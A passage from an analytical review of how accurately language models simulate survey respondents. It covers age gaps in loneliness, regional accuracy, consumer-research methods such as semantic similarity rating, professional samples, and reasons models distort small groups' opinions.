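| GPT-5.6 Terra, answering as a person | −0.23 | +0.65 | +0.39 | −0.47 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, estimating for the group | −0.95 | −0.85 | −0.59 | −0.69 |
| Mistral Small 4, answering as a person | +0.93 | +1.23 | +1.37 | +0.03 |
| Mistral Small 4, estimating for the group | −0.08 | +0.05 | −0.14 | −0.06 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, answering as a person | −0.93 | −0.86 | −0.63 | −0.74 |
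| DeepSeek V4 Flash, estimating for the group | −0.37 | −0.31 | −0.41 | −0.23 |

When answering as individual respondents, Mistral Small 4 gave older people higher loneliness scores than younger people in France, Italy and Poland, whichever wording the researchers used. GPT-5.6 Terra did so in Italy and Poland. Both models were fairly accurate for younger people but greatly overestimated loneliness among older people. In Poland, Mistral's average score for older people was 6.3, compared with 4.3 in the survey.

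Sampling error can't explain these reversals. The human gap was clearly below zero in all four countries, and it had the same direction in each country in a second sample from online consumer panels. The size of the gap is less certain, since the French gap was only −0.52 in the second sample, about half the figure in the table.

DeepSeek V4 Flash got the direction of the age gap right everywhere, and its gaps for France and Italy were almost exactly right. But it underestimated loneliness in both age groups by similar amounts, so a researcher who checked only the gap would have missed the errors. For France, it gave averages of 4.3 and 3.4, compared with 5.1 and 4.1 in the survey.

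Telling the model a person's age sometimes made its answers less accurate. For Mistral, leaving age out of the prompt and using the same answer for both groups was more accurate in all four countries. Small changes in wording also affected the results. The three prompts for GPT-5.6 Terra differed only in how they introduced the task, yet its gap for Sweden ranged from −1.70 to +0.90.

GPT-5.6 Terra's two sets of results are the most informative. When asked to estimate the real gap, it came within 0.05 points in France and Italy. When it answered as a person, its answers missed most of the French gap and reversed the Italian one. A lack of information about age and loneliness can't fully explain these errors, because the model gave good estimates when asked for them. It may have memorized the survey's published results, but if so, it didn't use them when answering as a respondent. Li and colleagues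 note that the errors fit the stereotype that old people are lonely, though their experiment can't show that the stereotype caused them.

The Claude models in Imam's study estimated the answers of whole groups, so their success may not carry over to personas. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* compared the two methods for whole populations and found no consistent benefit from personas. For Claude Fable 5.2, averaging 16 personas was worth 22 respondents, and directly estimating the share of people who gave each answer was worth 23. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the figures were 16 and 20.

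### Africa, Latin America and Asia

The newest comparison between regions covers only national populations. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* tested models on 160 questions from each of three survey programs, without giving them any real survey results. The table shows how many randomly chosen people would give an estimate as accurate as the models'.

| | European Social Survey | Afrobarometer | Latinobarómetro |
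|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 45 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 36 | 16 | 17 |
| OLMo 3 (7 billion parameters) | 9 | 5 | 5 |
| Uniform guess | 7.3 | 3.5 | 5.5 |

On an evenly split yes-or-no question, interviewing 45 people gives a typical error of 7.5 points, and interviewing 17 gives 12.1. Claude Fable 5.2 was therefore much less accurate for Africa and Latin America than for Europe. The small OLMo model was less accurate everywhere, but its accuracy varied less between regions. This fits what Ziems and colleagues found, that predictions improve faster with scale for populations that are well represented in English web text.

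The last row suggests that the regional gap is partly due to the questions. A uniform guess, which uses no knowledge of any country, was also least accurate for the African survey, probably because the answers there were further from an even split. The number of respondents a method is worth is inversely proportional to its squared error. The uniform guess's squared error was about 6.2 times Claude Fable 5.2's for Europe, 4.9 times for Africa and 3.1 times for Latin America. For GPT-6 Astra, the ratios were 4.9, 4.6 and 3.1. Relative to a uniform guess, the best models predicted Africans' answers almost as well as Europeans', and Latin Americans' considerably less well.

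Among the surveys used in these tests, Afrobarometer comes closest to covering people whose languages have little text online. But a national average for an African country doesn't show how accurate the models are for its smaller language communities, so that remains unknown. Another limitation is that Wang wrote the prompts in English, as did Li and colleagues, although their human respondents answered in many languages.

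Older models show a similar regional pattern when they predict individuals' answers. In *SocioBench* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), models answered as participants in the International Social Survey Programme, which covers more than 30 countries. On religion, GPT-4o matched 34.4% of African respondents' answers, 34.3% of South Americans' and 42.5% of Europeans'. On social inequality, it matched 29.6% for Africans and 37.8% for Europeans. But on social networks, it did slightly better for Africans (37.4%) than for Europeans (36.6%).

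All seven models in this comparison were less accurate for Africans than for Europeans on both religion and inequality, but they were all tested on the same few African respondents. The religion sample contained 500 people from 30 countries, or about 17 per country, so the African figures may come from a few dozen people or fewer. Newer models have since replaced all seven.

*The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* used GPT-5.4, a fairly recent model, to simulate 2,012 Singaporeans' answers to World Values Survey questions about immigration and which behaviors are justifiable. The average answers were moderately accurate, but the simulated opinions varied less than those of the real respondents and were related to one another differently. The study did not score ethnic or religious groups separately, so it can't show whether newer models have reduced the large errors that Tan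 and colleagues found for Malay respondents.

The main test in Latin America appears to show high accuracy and almost no differences between groups. In *Emulating Public Opinion*, González-Bustamante, Verelst and Cisternas (2025) compared simulated answers with a 2024 face-to-face survey of 1,482 Chileans. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of the model's predictions of an answer that are correct with the share of people who gave that answer that the model identifies. GPT-4o-mini, the only model they tested on groups, scored 3.4 points higher for people aged 45 to 59 than for those aged 18 to 29. It did about equally well for men and women, and for urban and rural residents.

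High scores on this measure do not require any knowledge of groups. The best result in the study was an accuracy of 0.94 and an F1 score of 0.91 on trust in political parties, with identical figures for GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 4 Maverick. If a share p of people give the most common answer and a model assigns that answer to everyone, its accuracy is p and its average F1 score, weighted by how common each answer is, is

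2p² / (1 + p)

For p = 0.94, this is 0.91. The three models therefore almost certainly gave every Chilean the same answer. When nearly everyone distrusts the parties, that answer is right for most people, but it can't identify the people who trust them.

The model may have matched Chileans aged 45 to 59 better only because they agreed with each other more than younger people did. Under the same formula, a model that gives everyone the most common answer would score 0.91 for a group in which 94% agree and 0.85 for one in which 90% agree. A small difference in agreement within groups can therefore produce a gap larger than the 3.4 points between the age groups, even if the model has no information about either group.

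## Tests in consumer research

Market researchers mostly ask which brands people recognize, what they buy and whether a new product appeals to them. Party loyalty makes many political answers easy to guess but helps little with these questions. Yet one of the most favorable results for synthetic samples comes from consumer research.

*LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Rismal and colleagues, 2025) tested synthetic consumers on 57 surveys about ideas for personal care products. The researchers work for Colgate-Palmolive, which makes toothpaste and soap, and PyMC Labs, a statistics consultancy. Each survey showed 150 to 400 Americans a slide describing one hypothetical product and asked how likely they were to buy it, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes). In total, 9,300 people took part. The researchers then gave GPT-4o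 and Gemini 2.0 Flash the same slides and had them answer as each of these people, using whatever the surveys had recorded about the person's age, gender, region, income and ethnicity.

### From a written reaction to a rating

When the researchers asked the models for a number, the answer was usually 3 and almost never 1 or 5. Most people had answered 4 or 5. The researchers therefore had the models reply in words, and converted the words into ratings with a method they call semantic similarity rating:

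1. The model reads the persona and the slide, and writes a short reaction, for example that the product looks handy but a little expensive.
2. An embedding model, a program that represents the meaning of a text as a long list of numbers, converts the reaction. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. The embedding model also converts five reference sentences, one for each rating. They range from a statement that a purchase is very unlikely to a statement that it is very likely.
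4. A script calculates how similar the reaction is to each reference sentence.
5. The script turns the five similarities into a probability for each rating.
6. It does the same with five other sets of reference sentences and averages the six results.

If s(r) is the similarity to the reference sentence for rating r, and s(min) is the lowest of the five similarities, the probability in step 5 is

p(r) = (s(r) − s(min)) / Σ (s(k) − s(min))

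with the sum running over all five ratings. Suppose the similarities for ratings 1 to 5 are 0.30, 0.34, 0.40, 0.50 and 0.46. Subtracting 0.30 from each leaves 0, 0.04, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.16, which add up to 0.50. The probabilities are then 0%, 8%, 20%, 40% and 32%, and the average rating is 3.96. Without the subtraction, the five probabilities would be almost equal, because even sentences with opposite meanings are similar when they cover the same subject.

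Maier and colleagues scored each set of synthetic ratings by comparing the share of answers at or below each point on the scale with the human share. A score of 1 means the two distributions match exactly. GPT-4o scored 0.26 when it gave numbers directly and 0.88 with the new method.

Some of this improvement comes from the conversion itself, which spreads every reaction over several ratings. If 300 synthetic consumers all wrote the reaction in the example, the results would still show 8% of them answering 2 and 32% answering 5. A realistic spread of ratings is therefore weak evidence that synthetic consumers disagree with each other as much as real ones do.

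In a test by a German research institute, Kaiser, Kaiser and colleagues (2026, *Leaving Insight to Digital Twins?*) surveyed 461 Americans who regularly buy soft drinks and had GPT-4o answer as each of them. The model wrote its reactions in words, and the researchers converted each one to the single most similar rating, so any variation had to come from the reactions. The model's ratings varied more than when it gave numbers directly, but less than the human ratings, and they were too positive.

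*Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026) tested semantic similarity rating on 69 cases from eight subject areas. The method was 29 percentage points more accurate with natural-sounding reference sentences than with formal ones. It gave exactly the right rating in 65% to 77% of cases, compared with 83% for GPT-4o and 87% for Claude when those models rated the text themselves. The models' own ratings had only about a quarter of the variance of the semantic similarity ratings, which the paper treats as false precision. Since semantic similarity rating was less accurate, some of its extra variance may be error.

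Maier and colleagues adjusted their reference sentences by hand to suit the same 57 surveys they reported results on. They acknowledge that nobody knows how well the sentences would work elsewhere. The method still did fairly well when they wrote new sentences for a different question, about how relevant the product was, but this test used the same products and respondents.

### What the 90% measures

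According to the paper, the method achieves "90% of human test–retest reliability". The researchers based this figure on how closely the average synthetic ratings followed the average human ratings across the 57 products. It is not the percentage of answers that were right, and nobody took a survey twice. The correlation was 0.72 for both models, so the synthetic averages could explain about half of the variation in the human averages.

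Human averages based on a few hundred people contain sampling error, which limits how high this correlation can go. To estimate the limit, the researchers repeatedly split each survey's respondents into two random halves and correlated the halves' average ratings. The paper's figures imply a correlation of roughly 0.8 between the halves. The 90% is the first correlation divided by the correlation between the halves, after matching the sample sizes.

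Like the normalized accuracy of the interview twins, this measure can exceed 100%. A perfect forecast would do so because it would match the true averages, without the sampling error in both human halves. If the halves correlate at 0.8 with each other, such a forecast would correlate with either half at √0.8, or 0.89, and would score 0.89/0.8, or 112%. The result of 90% is still good, but it leaves more room for improvement than the 10 points between it and 100%.

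The score also doesn't measure the size of the differences between products. The human averages were all close to 4.0, with a standard deviation of 0.1 to 0.2 points. GPT-4o's averages centered on 3.77, with a standard deviation of 0.31. Maier and colleagues suggest that the wider spread could help companies tell good ideas from bad ones. But exaggerating every difference adds no information about which product is better, and a company that took the numbers literally would expect much larger differences in demand than its own surveys show.

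The products were hypothetical and the human answers were statements of intent, so none of these figures concern sales. Maier and colleagues describe such statements as noisy and prone to bias. They add that synthetic consumers cannot fully capture the effects of budgets, culture or marketing on what people buy.

The models did use the product descriptions, however. The researchers trained LightGBM, a standard machine-learning method, on human ratings from half of the surveys and tested it on the other half. It reached 65% of the retest correlation, compared with 88% for GPT-4o on the same test. LightGBM was given the respondents' demographics and each product's category, price tier and source, but not its description. The comparison shows that reading the description is useful, but not that a language model beats a statistical method when both have the same information.

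### Age, income and the missing profile

Among the human respondents, middle-aged people were more willing to buy the products than younger or older people. GPT-4o reproduced this pattern, while Gemini reproduced only the lower interest among the young. Both models also gave lower ratings for personas with money problems, as real people with money problems did. They matched the human ratings less well on gender and region, although those traits made little difference to how people answered. Maier and colleagues say the models also did not consistently reproduce patterns by ethnicity, which only nine of the surveys recorded.

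These results are averages over all the products, but a company usually wants to know which product appeals to which group. If older people like half of the products more than other people do and the other half less, their overall average may be close to everyone else's. Testing accuracy for each product and group would be difficult with the human data, because a group that makes up 10% of the respondents has only 15 to 40 members in each survey.

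The researchers also ran the models without any information about the respondent. The table shows the results for written reactions, averaged over the six sets of reference sentences.

| Model and material | Match to human distribution, with profile | Without profile | Share of retest correlation, with profile | Without profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, product text | 0.84 | 0.91 | 82.5% | 47.4% |
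| Gemini 2.0 Flash, product text | 0.80 | 0.91 | 73.0% | 57.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, product slide | 0.80 | 0.91 | 90.6% | 15.5% |

Removing the profile made the distribution of ratings more realistic but the ranking of products much worse. The size of the loss is uncertain, because Gemini's score on the slides fell from 91% to 16% in one comparison but only from 92% to 50% with the best single set of reference sentences. Without a profile, the models rated almost every product highly, as people do in these surveys. A company that checked only the distribution of ratings would therefore have picked the version that was worst at telling products apart.

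Maier and colleagues conclude that a model needs a detailed persona to make use of the product information. Differences between respondents could also explain the result. Each product had its own respondents, so if some products went to people with less money, a model could rate those products lower without using the product information. Using the same personas for every product would test this.

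Maier and colleagues expect their method to work only where the training data include plenty of discussion of similar products, as they do for toothpaste. They warn that the method "will not conjure valid consumer preferences" for subjects with little such text.

### Coffee, soft drinks and plant-based meat

Verasight, which sells human interviews and ran the political tests described above, found much larger errors on questions about coffee. For *Synthetic Sampling Report for Market Research* (Morris and Leff, 2025), the full report behind *LLMs Misread Real Consumer Behavior*, it had GPT-5 answer as 1,519 American adults it had surveyed in September 2025. The average error was 19.8 percentage points, compared with about 4 in Verasight's first political test.

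| | Humans | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Have heard of Starbucks | 91% | 100% |
| Have heard of Dunkin' | 87% | 100% |
| Bought coffee from Dunkin' in the past year | 47% | 92% |
| Drink coffee at least once a day | 56% | 91% |
| Never drink coffee | 17% | 0% |

The model also overestimated awareness of Peet's Coffee, a smaller chain, by 25.5 points. However, models do not always misjudge lesser-known brands the most. Kaiser and colleagues found that GPT-4o correctly favored famous soft drink brands such as Coca-Cola over obscure ones such as Moxie, but exaggerated people's liking for both, especially for the famous brands.

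Morris and Leff also described six invented autumn drinks and asked human and synthetic respondents which they would most like to buy. Four of the drinks were each chosen by between 18% and 21% of people, but 66% of the synthetic respondents chose the same drink, a spiced pumpkin latte with a toasted marshmallow topping. A model that picks the most likely answer for every persona would always choose a drink with a 21% share if each of the others had slightly less.

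Differences in method help to explain why the results of the coffee and toothpaste studies differ so much. Maier and colleagues asked about one product at a time and scored the ranking of the averages, while Morris and Leff scored the percentages. In the toothpaste study, GPT-4o's direct ratings matched the human distribution badly but still reached about 80% of the retest correlation. Models may therefore rank products fairly well even when their estimates of demand are too inaccurate to use.

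Language models also have trouble with some common survey formats. Brand surveys, for example, often ask people to tick every brand they have bought. On questions of this kind in Morris and Leff's later survey, GPT-5.2 never chose 24 of the 77 answer options for any respondent.

Adding each person's coffee habits to the persona reduced the average error on a question about Starbucks prices from 20 to 9 points. The error on the autumn drinks fell from 18 to 11, a reduction of 39%, although the report gives it as 50%. Even with the added information, none of the simulated respondents said that Starbucks charges about the same as other chains.

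The improved personas also underestimated the Net Promoter Scores of all four brands tested, by 18 points on average. This score is the percentage of people who rate their likelihood of recommending a brand at 9 or 10 out of 10, minus the percentage who rate it at 6 or below. A model can underestimate the score even when its average rating is too high. If 60% of people answer 9 and 40% answer 2, the average is 6.2 and the score is +20. A model that answers 7 for everyone has a higher average but a score of 0.

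Morris and Leff did not score any customer groups separately, because they considered the overall results too inaccurate for that to be worthwhile.

A study by Jahn, Klinke, Guhl and Murr shows why a company can't adequately check a synthetic sample just by running it again and seeing whether the results hold. According to *Consistently Wrong*, a report from their research center (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026), they surveyed people about plant-based meat in three weekly waves. Alongside the three human samples, they generated 21 synthetic ones with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini, for a total of 11,648 observations on 123 variables.

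Synthetic samples from a single prompt had an average consistency rate of 0.59 from wave to wave. Building the respondents one after another raised the rate to 0.75. The most consistent method, which created a varied set of personas and then expanded it into a larger sample, reached 0.86, almost the same as the 0.87 for the human samples. But agreement with the human answers stayed below 0.50 in nearly every synthetic condition, and the more elaborate methods did little to improve it.

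Neither repetition nor a larger number of generated answers removes a constant error. Jahn and colleagues also found that demographics and broad preferences were easier to reproduce from week to week than product perceptions and the relationships between variables, which market researchers use to work out who buys a product and why.

### Choosing which customers to target

Companies often use survey results to decide which group of customers to target. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) warns that a synthetic consumer panel can get the overall results right while reversing the differences between groups. To see how such errors would affect targeting, *When Synthetic Users Fail* compared which group scored highest on each question among real people and among synthetic ones. The study used the General Social Survey and the World Values Survey, which cover social attitudes and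 values, so its findings apply only indirectly to products.

| Claude Sonnet 4.6, one answer per persona | United States | 63 countries |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring group was the wrong one | 50% of comparisons | 72% |
| Gap between highest and lowest groups, compared with the human gap | 2.3 times | 2.5 times |

In 28% of the international comparisons, the model produced a gap of at least 25 points between groups that differed by no more than 10 in reality. One question was whether the government or individuals should be responsible for providing for people. Real respondents with different levels of education differed by less than 5 points, while the synthetic respondents differed by 74.

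Sampling noise probably accounts for some of these errors. The human figures come from the full surveys, but each model answered each question for only about 100 people, twice per person. Dividing 200 answers among seven political groups leaves about 28 per group. If every group had the same 20% chance of giving a certain answer, the highest and lowest of the seven results would typically differ by about 20 points. A small sample of real people would often point to the wrong group too. Noise can't explain a gap of 74 points, but the typical exaggeration is likely to be smaller than the table suggests.

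The study also measured how much of the variation in answers each trait explained. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in the models' answers. Asking the models for a probability for each answer instead of a single choice brought the overall distribution much closer to the human one, but they still exaggerated the role of demographics. Sonnet 4.6 did so more than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Reversing the order of the answer options, which should make no difference, changed about 10% of the two Claude models' answers to the American questions, while rerunning the same prompt changed 1% to 3%.

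The simple method of using a table of each demographic group's usual answers matched or beat all four models in this study. A company with a new product has no such table, but an existing survey about a similar product could provide a rough substitute. A synthetic sample would need to do better than that substitute to be worth using.

### Physicians, developers and business buyers

Companies pay most for interviews with rare, busy people, such as physicians and corporate purchasers, so synthetic samples would save the most money there. Some companies already use them for hard-to-reach groups. Bain's *Synthetic Customers Earn Their Stripes* reports that US Bank has studied the views of very wealthy households this way. But public tests on specialized groups are scarce, and none appear to cover the owners of unusual products. The few tests on professionals are mostly small, and several are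 about subjects other than buying.

The most detailed test is a medical study, *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* (Avnat, Yanko and colleagues, 2026). It used a 2017 survey in which 137 American primary care physicians said which preventive services they would discuss with two hypothetical patients, in a long visit and a short one. Seven models, including GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-R1, answered in the role of 137 physicians with the same mix of age, sex, experience, working hours and type of practice.

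The models ranked the services in nearly the same order as the physicians, with an average correlation of 0.83. The physicians largely agreed on 30 of the 50 combinations of patient, visit and service, with either at least 75% or at most 25% likely to discuss the service. The models matched them in 94% of these cases, but in only 21% of the other 20, where physicians were divided. For example, 38% of physicians would probably bring up diet, exercise or weight in a short visit, compared with 8.8% of the synthetic physicians. A sample of 137 has a margin of error of about 8 points, so that difference is too large to be due to chance.

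The models' ratings also varied much less than the physicians'. This seriously limits their use to drug and device companies, which have little reason to survey physicians on matters where nearly all of them agree. The human results had been public since 2020, so the models may have had the advantage of seeing them in training.

Miklian, Hoelscher and Katsos (2026), in *Stochastic Parrots or Singing in Harmony?*, used questions that they believed no survey had asked before. They first polled 420 software developers in Silicon Valley about ethics and politics at work, then gave the questionnaire to five AI systems, including ChatGPT and Claude, and had each generate 420 respondents. The synthetic developers had plausible demographics and political views. But 74% of the real developers said they would build a feature that restricts people's freedom if their company pressed them to, compared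 with about 30% of the synthetic ones.

The systems also missed how political groups differed. Among the real developers, centrists were the least concerned about the effects of technology, and the far left and far right shared many criticisms of it. The synthetic samples instead showed an ordinary split between left and right, with centrists as the reasonable middle. The models' results resembled each other more than they resembled the human ones, so a company that compared several models would have found them agreeing on the wrong answer and might have trusted it. Silicon Valley developers are a well-known group, but a model can have plenty of text about a profession and still lack information on how its members would answer a new question.

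Business buyers are the closest match to what companies want from synthetic samples. Emporia Research's *Real Insights or Robotic Responses* compared real and synthetic managers who help choose their employers' technology suppliers. It found that 45% of the real managers were "somewhat satisfied" with their work-life balance, compared with 100% of the synthetic managers built from AI-written personas. Emporia recruits professionals for surveys, so it competes with synthetic samples. The article is undated and doesn't name the model, which was probably an early one. The more recent *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) applies similar tests to cybersecurity professionals.

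The best result for business buyers comes from *Can AI Forecast B2B Adoption?*, a Research World article by practitioners who built a simulation for a client. It describes a choice experiment with 160 real software buyers. Each buyer saw pairs of products that differed in nine features, such as price and security, and could choose either product or keep their current software. The real buyers chose a new product 53% of the time, while an AI model with ordinary personas did so 98% of the time.

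The practitioners then rebuilt the personas from more than 100 recorded interviews and sales calls, which reduced the error in the adoption rate to 19 points. Adding each buyer's attachment to their current supplier and reasons for saying no reduced it to 3 points. Adding a short introduction to the product category reduced it to 1.2 points, but made the model worse at identifying which features mattered most to buyers. More detailed reasons for refusing lowered the predicted adoption rate to 38%, well below the real figure.

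The small error is weak evidence of accuracy, because the practitioners compared all five versions with the same human result. The five predicted adoption rates ranged from 38% to 98%, so one of them could easily have landed near 53% by chance. A better test would fix the method in advance and use it to predict the result of a new study. The simulation was also much less accurate for individual buyers, where its accuracy above chance was less than half that of a statistical model trained on human choices. For features that buyers can judge only after using a product, such as ease of setup, the simulation sometimes predicted that buyers would like something they disliked.

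## Why accuracy falls for small groups

The usual explanation for these errors is that language models are trained on too little text by and about small groups. In *SocioBench*, for example, Wang and colleagues blamed uneven training data for the models' uneven accuracy across subjects, although they did not measure the data. The shortage of text probably causes some of the error, but on its own it should make small groups look too much like everyone else. Several studies have instead found that models exaggerate the differences between groups.

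### Who writes the text

A language model learns by predicting the next word in an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web, so it can learn what people think only if somebody wrote it down. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) note in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray* that 37% of the world's population has never used the internet, and that some cultures rely more on speech than on writing. Even among people online, few write much about zoning or loneliness, and those with no opinion on a subject have little reason to write about it.

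Models also learn rare facts less reliably than common ones. Each passage of training text adjusts the model's parameters slightly, and later passages adjust them again, so a fact that appears in thousands of documents has a much stronger lasting effect than one that appears twice. Researchers can study this when a model and its training text are both public. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) uses the OLMo models and Dolma, an open collection of training text, to link how often names appear in the text to a model's tendency to treat two equivalent facts differently. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly links how often something appears in training text to how popular a model judges it to be.

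A group's opinions are harder for a language model to learn than most facts. The capital of France appears in thousands of documents, but very few give the share of dental hygienists who support a tax cut. The model has to infer that share from scattered remarks by individuals or from published polls, which rarely cover small groups.

### A toy model of thin data

A simple formula shows what thin data should do to a model's estimates. It is a toy model, meant as an illustration and not as a description of how language models work:

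prediction = w × group evidence + (1 − w) × population share

The group evidence is the share of the group that would agree with a statement, judging by what the model has read. The weight w, between 0 and 1, is how much that evidence counts. Suppose 50% of the population and 80% of a group agree. If the model has read a lot about the group, w might be 0.9 and the prediction 77%, but if it has read little, w might be 0.2 and the prediction 56%.

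Pulling an uncertain estimate toward the average is often sensible, and statisticians do it deliberately when they have few interviews from a group. But it causes larger errors for groups with unusual views. If the evidence about a group is accurate and is given weight w, the error is (1 − w) times the distance between the group and the population. With w at 0.2 and the population at 50%, the estimate is 24 points too low for a group at 80% and 4 points too low for a group at 55%.

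The toy model also shows how the topline can stay accurate. If w is the same for every group, the errors cancel out exactly. For example, if the group at 80% makes up a tenth of the population, everyone else averages 46.7%. With w at 0.2, the predictions are 56% and 49.3%, which still average 50% across the population.

The results in Wang, Shan and Ku's *Necessary for What?* (2026) allow a rough estimate of w. They gave eleven open-weight models 15 demographic facts about a real person and eight of that person's survey answers, and had the models predict the person's answers to other questions. The people were 1,000 members of Pew's panel, answering questions about economic inequality, and 1,513 Americans in a survey on national identity. For pairs of groups that clearly differed, by at least 5 points, the median model predicted differences about a fifth of their real size in both surveys.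 In the toy model, the predicted difference between two groups with the same weight is w times the real one, so this corresponds to a w of about 0.2.

The amount of text about a group can't be the only thing that determines w. For religious groups in the Pew panel, the median model kept 63% of the size of differences in people's circumstances, such as savings and debts, but none of the size of differences in their attitudes. The amount of training text about Catholics was the same in both cases. Across all groups, the median model reproduced 76% of the differences in circumstances and 22% of the differences in attitudes with the right direction and a size of at least 5 points. Circumstances depend more closely than attitudes on income, age and education, so a model can often predict them without any training text about the particular group.

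The profiles contained more information than the language models used. Wang, Shan and Ku trained a regression on other people's answers to each question and gave it the same facts about each person that the language models received. It reproduced 92% of the differences in circumstances and 77% of those in attitudes. A researcher with a new question has no such answers to train on, but the result shows that group attitudes are not too varied to predict from these facts.

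### Text about a group and text by it

The toy model assumes that what the language model has read about a group is accurate. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson give a reason to doubt this. People writing online rarely say who they are, so a language model has no direct way to learn that a given opinion came from a blind person. When a text mentions blind people, its author may well be sighted. A model that answers as a blind person may therefore be imitating what sighted people write about blind people.

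To test this, the researchers recruited 3,200 people and studied 16 identities defined by race, gender, age and disability. Some participants answered questions as themselves, and others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. Four models from 2023, including GPT-4, answered the same questions in the role of each group. The researchers compared the models' answers with both sets of human answers, using six measures of similarity.

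One question asked what it is like to belong to the group in American society today. Four models and six measures gave 24 comparisons for each identity. The models were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 18 comparisons for people with impaired vision, 16 for non-binary people and 23 for White people. White Americans are not a small group, but the researchers' explanation is that White people seldom mention their own race, so text that does mention it often comes from someone else.

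On political questions, the models' answers in the role of women or members of Generation Z resembled outsiders' imitations in just over half of the comparisons, while their answers in the role of White people mostly did not. In one answer about immigration, a model playing a person with impaired vision wrote that it couldn't see the details of the Mexican border. Writers usually mention that someone is blind only when it matters to their point, so a model may have learned to treat any trait in its prompt as relevant.

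Names worked better than labels for some groups. When the prompt used a name such as Darnell Pierre instead of the words "Black man", the models' answers usually moved closer to those of Black participants. Because changing the prompt adds no training data, the models must already have learned something from text by Black Americans that the label did not bring out.

Wang, Shan and Ku found a similar reliance on labels when they shuffled the demographic profiles, so that each prompt combined one person's earlier answers with a different person's profile. The median model reproduced 36% of the real group differences in the Pew panel when they grouped its predictions by the profile in the prompt, and 12% when they grouped them by the traits of the people who had given the earlier answers. For example, people earning at least $100,000 were 45 points more likely to own stocks or similar investments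 than people earning $30,000 to $50,000. The shuffled predictions differed by 51 points between the two income labels, and by 2 points between the people who actually had those incomes.

If the language model has read a caricature of a group, the toy model can overstate the group's difference from the population as well as understate it. The table gives the toy model's predictions for a group in which 80% agree, compared with 50% of the population.

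| Weight on group evidence | Text suggests 80% | Text suggests 95% | Text suggests 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 77% | 90.5% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 65% | 72.5% | 35% |
| 0.2 | 56% | 59% | 44% |

The model's estimate makes a group look more extreme than it is only when the text about the group is a caricature and the model gives that text a lot of weight. At a weight of 0.5, even the caricature leaves the estimate too close to the population. Exaggeration should therefore be most common for groups that people write about a lot, and for questions where the real difference is small and so easy to overshoot.

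Republicans fit this description. They are one of the largest groups in American surveys and are widely written about, yet all 31 models in the party comparison by Shor and colleagues were less accurate for Republicans than for Democrats. Pew's digital twins also performed poorly for Republicans, and *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* reports the same party gap in three models on vaccine safety. A shortage of text about Republicans can't be the reason, but the kind of text could be. People wrote the training data, and Shor and colleagues point out that people also have distorted ideas of how polarized the parties are. Repeating the experiment on outsiders' imitations with Democrats answering as Republicans would show whether the models make the same errors as Democrats.

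Caricature doesn't explain every error for a familiar group, however. In the Pew panel, Black respondents were 20 points less likely than White respondents to say that the federal government should not make reducing inequality a priority. Seven of the eleven models in *Necessary for What?* put the two groups within 5 points of each other. Much has been written about race and inequality in America, and a model that had absorbed the stereotypes in that writing would have produced a large gap.

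### Why studies find opposite distortions

*Synthetic Users Match the Headline and Get the Segments Wrong* (Pipeline Mag, October 2026), an AI-written article, compares two studies with opposite results. In one, the Nielsen Norman Group, a consultancy that studies how people use websites and software, asked 604 professionals and 120 synthetic respondents the same question about terminology. About 70% of the professionals and 84% of the synthetic respondents used terms based on "UX" (user experience). Among product managers, 44% of the real respondents and 93% of the synthetic ones did.

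The article describes this as flattening, because the synthetic respondents gave the most common answer more often than real people did and differed less by profession. But real product managers were 26 points below the human average, while synthetic ones were 9 points above the synthetic average. With so few synthetic respondents, those 9 points could be chance. The 49-point error for product managers is too large to be chance, and also too large to be explained by a pull toward the human average, which would have given 70% at most.

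In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, the gaps between a model's highest and lowest groups were typically more than twice as large as the gaps among human respondents. Pipeline Mag suggests that models may flatten differences between professions while exaggerating differences in attitudes linked to identity. Wang, Shan and Ku's results count against this, because their models flattened differences in attitudes by religion, race and ethnic origin.

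A better explanation is that the studies counted different things. Wang, Shan and Ku measured the size of gaps only for pairs of groups that really differed by at least 5 points. *When Synthetic Users Fail* included questions on which the groups barely differed, and looked for divisions that the models had invented. Suppose the real gaps on three questions are 2, 10 and 30 points, and a model produces a gap of 10 points on each. The model exaggerates the first gap fivefold and reduces the last to a third of its real size. A study will therefore report flattening if it leaves out small gaps, and exaggeration if it looks for false divisions.

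Accuracy would fall for small groups with any model that produced differences between groups bearing little relation to the real ones, and there is good evidence that many models do this. In *Population Fidelity*, the correlation between the models' pattern of group differences and the human pattern was typically close to zero.

The measure matters too. *When Synthetic Users Fail* relies partly on eta squared, the share of the total variation in answers that lies between groups:

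eta squared = variation between groups / (variation between groups + variation within groups)

Political views explain about 10% of the variation in Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but between 60% and 69% of the variation in the models' answers. A model can produce a higher percentage without exaggerating the difference between group averages if its answers vary too little within each group. Suppose two equally large groups average 4.2 and 3.8 on a seven-point scale, with a standard deviation of 1.5 within each group. Group membership then explains 1.7% of the variation. If a model gets both averages right but its answers have a standard deviation of only 0.2 within each group, group membership explains 50%.

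A model that portrays a group's members as too alike can also exaggerate the differences between groups. If 60% of a group agree with a statement and the model's estimate is 95%, the group looks both more uniform and more extreme than it is. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson use "flattening" to mean portraying a group's members as too alike, while Wang, Shan and Ku use it to mean making different groups too alike.

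### Giving the likeliest answer

When people with the same recorded traits disagree, a model can still estimate the group's answers accurately if it predicts the split correctly. The estimate becomes less accurate when the model favors the most likely answer too strongly. The table shows this effect for two pairs of groups.

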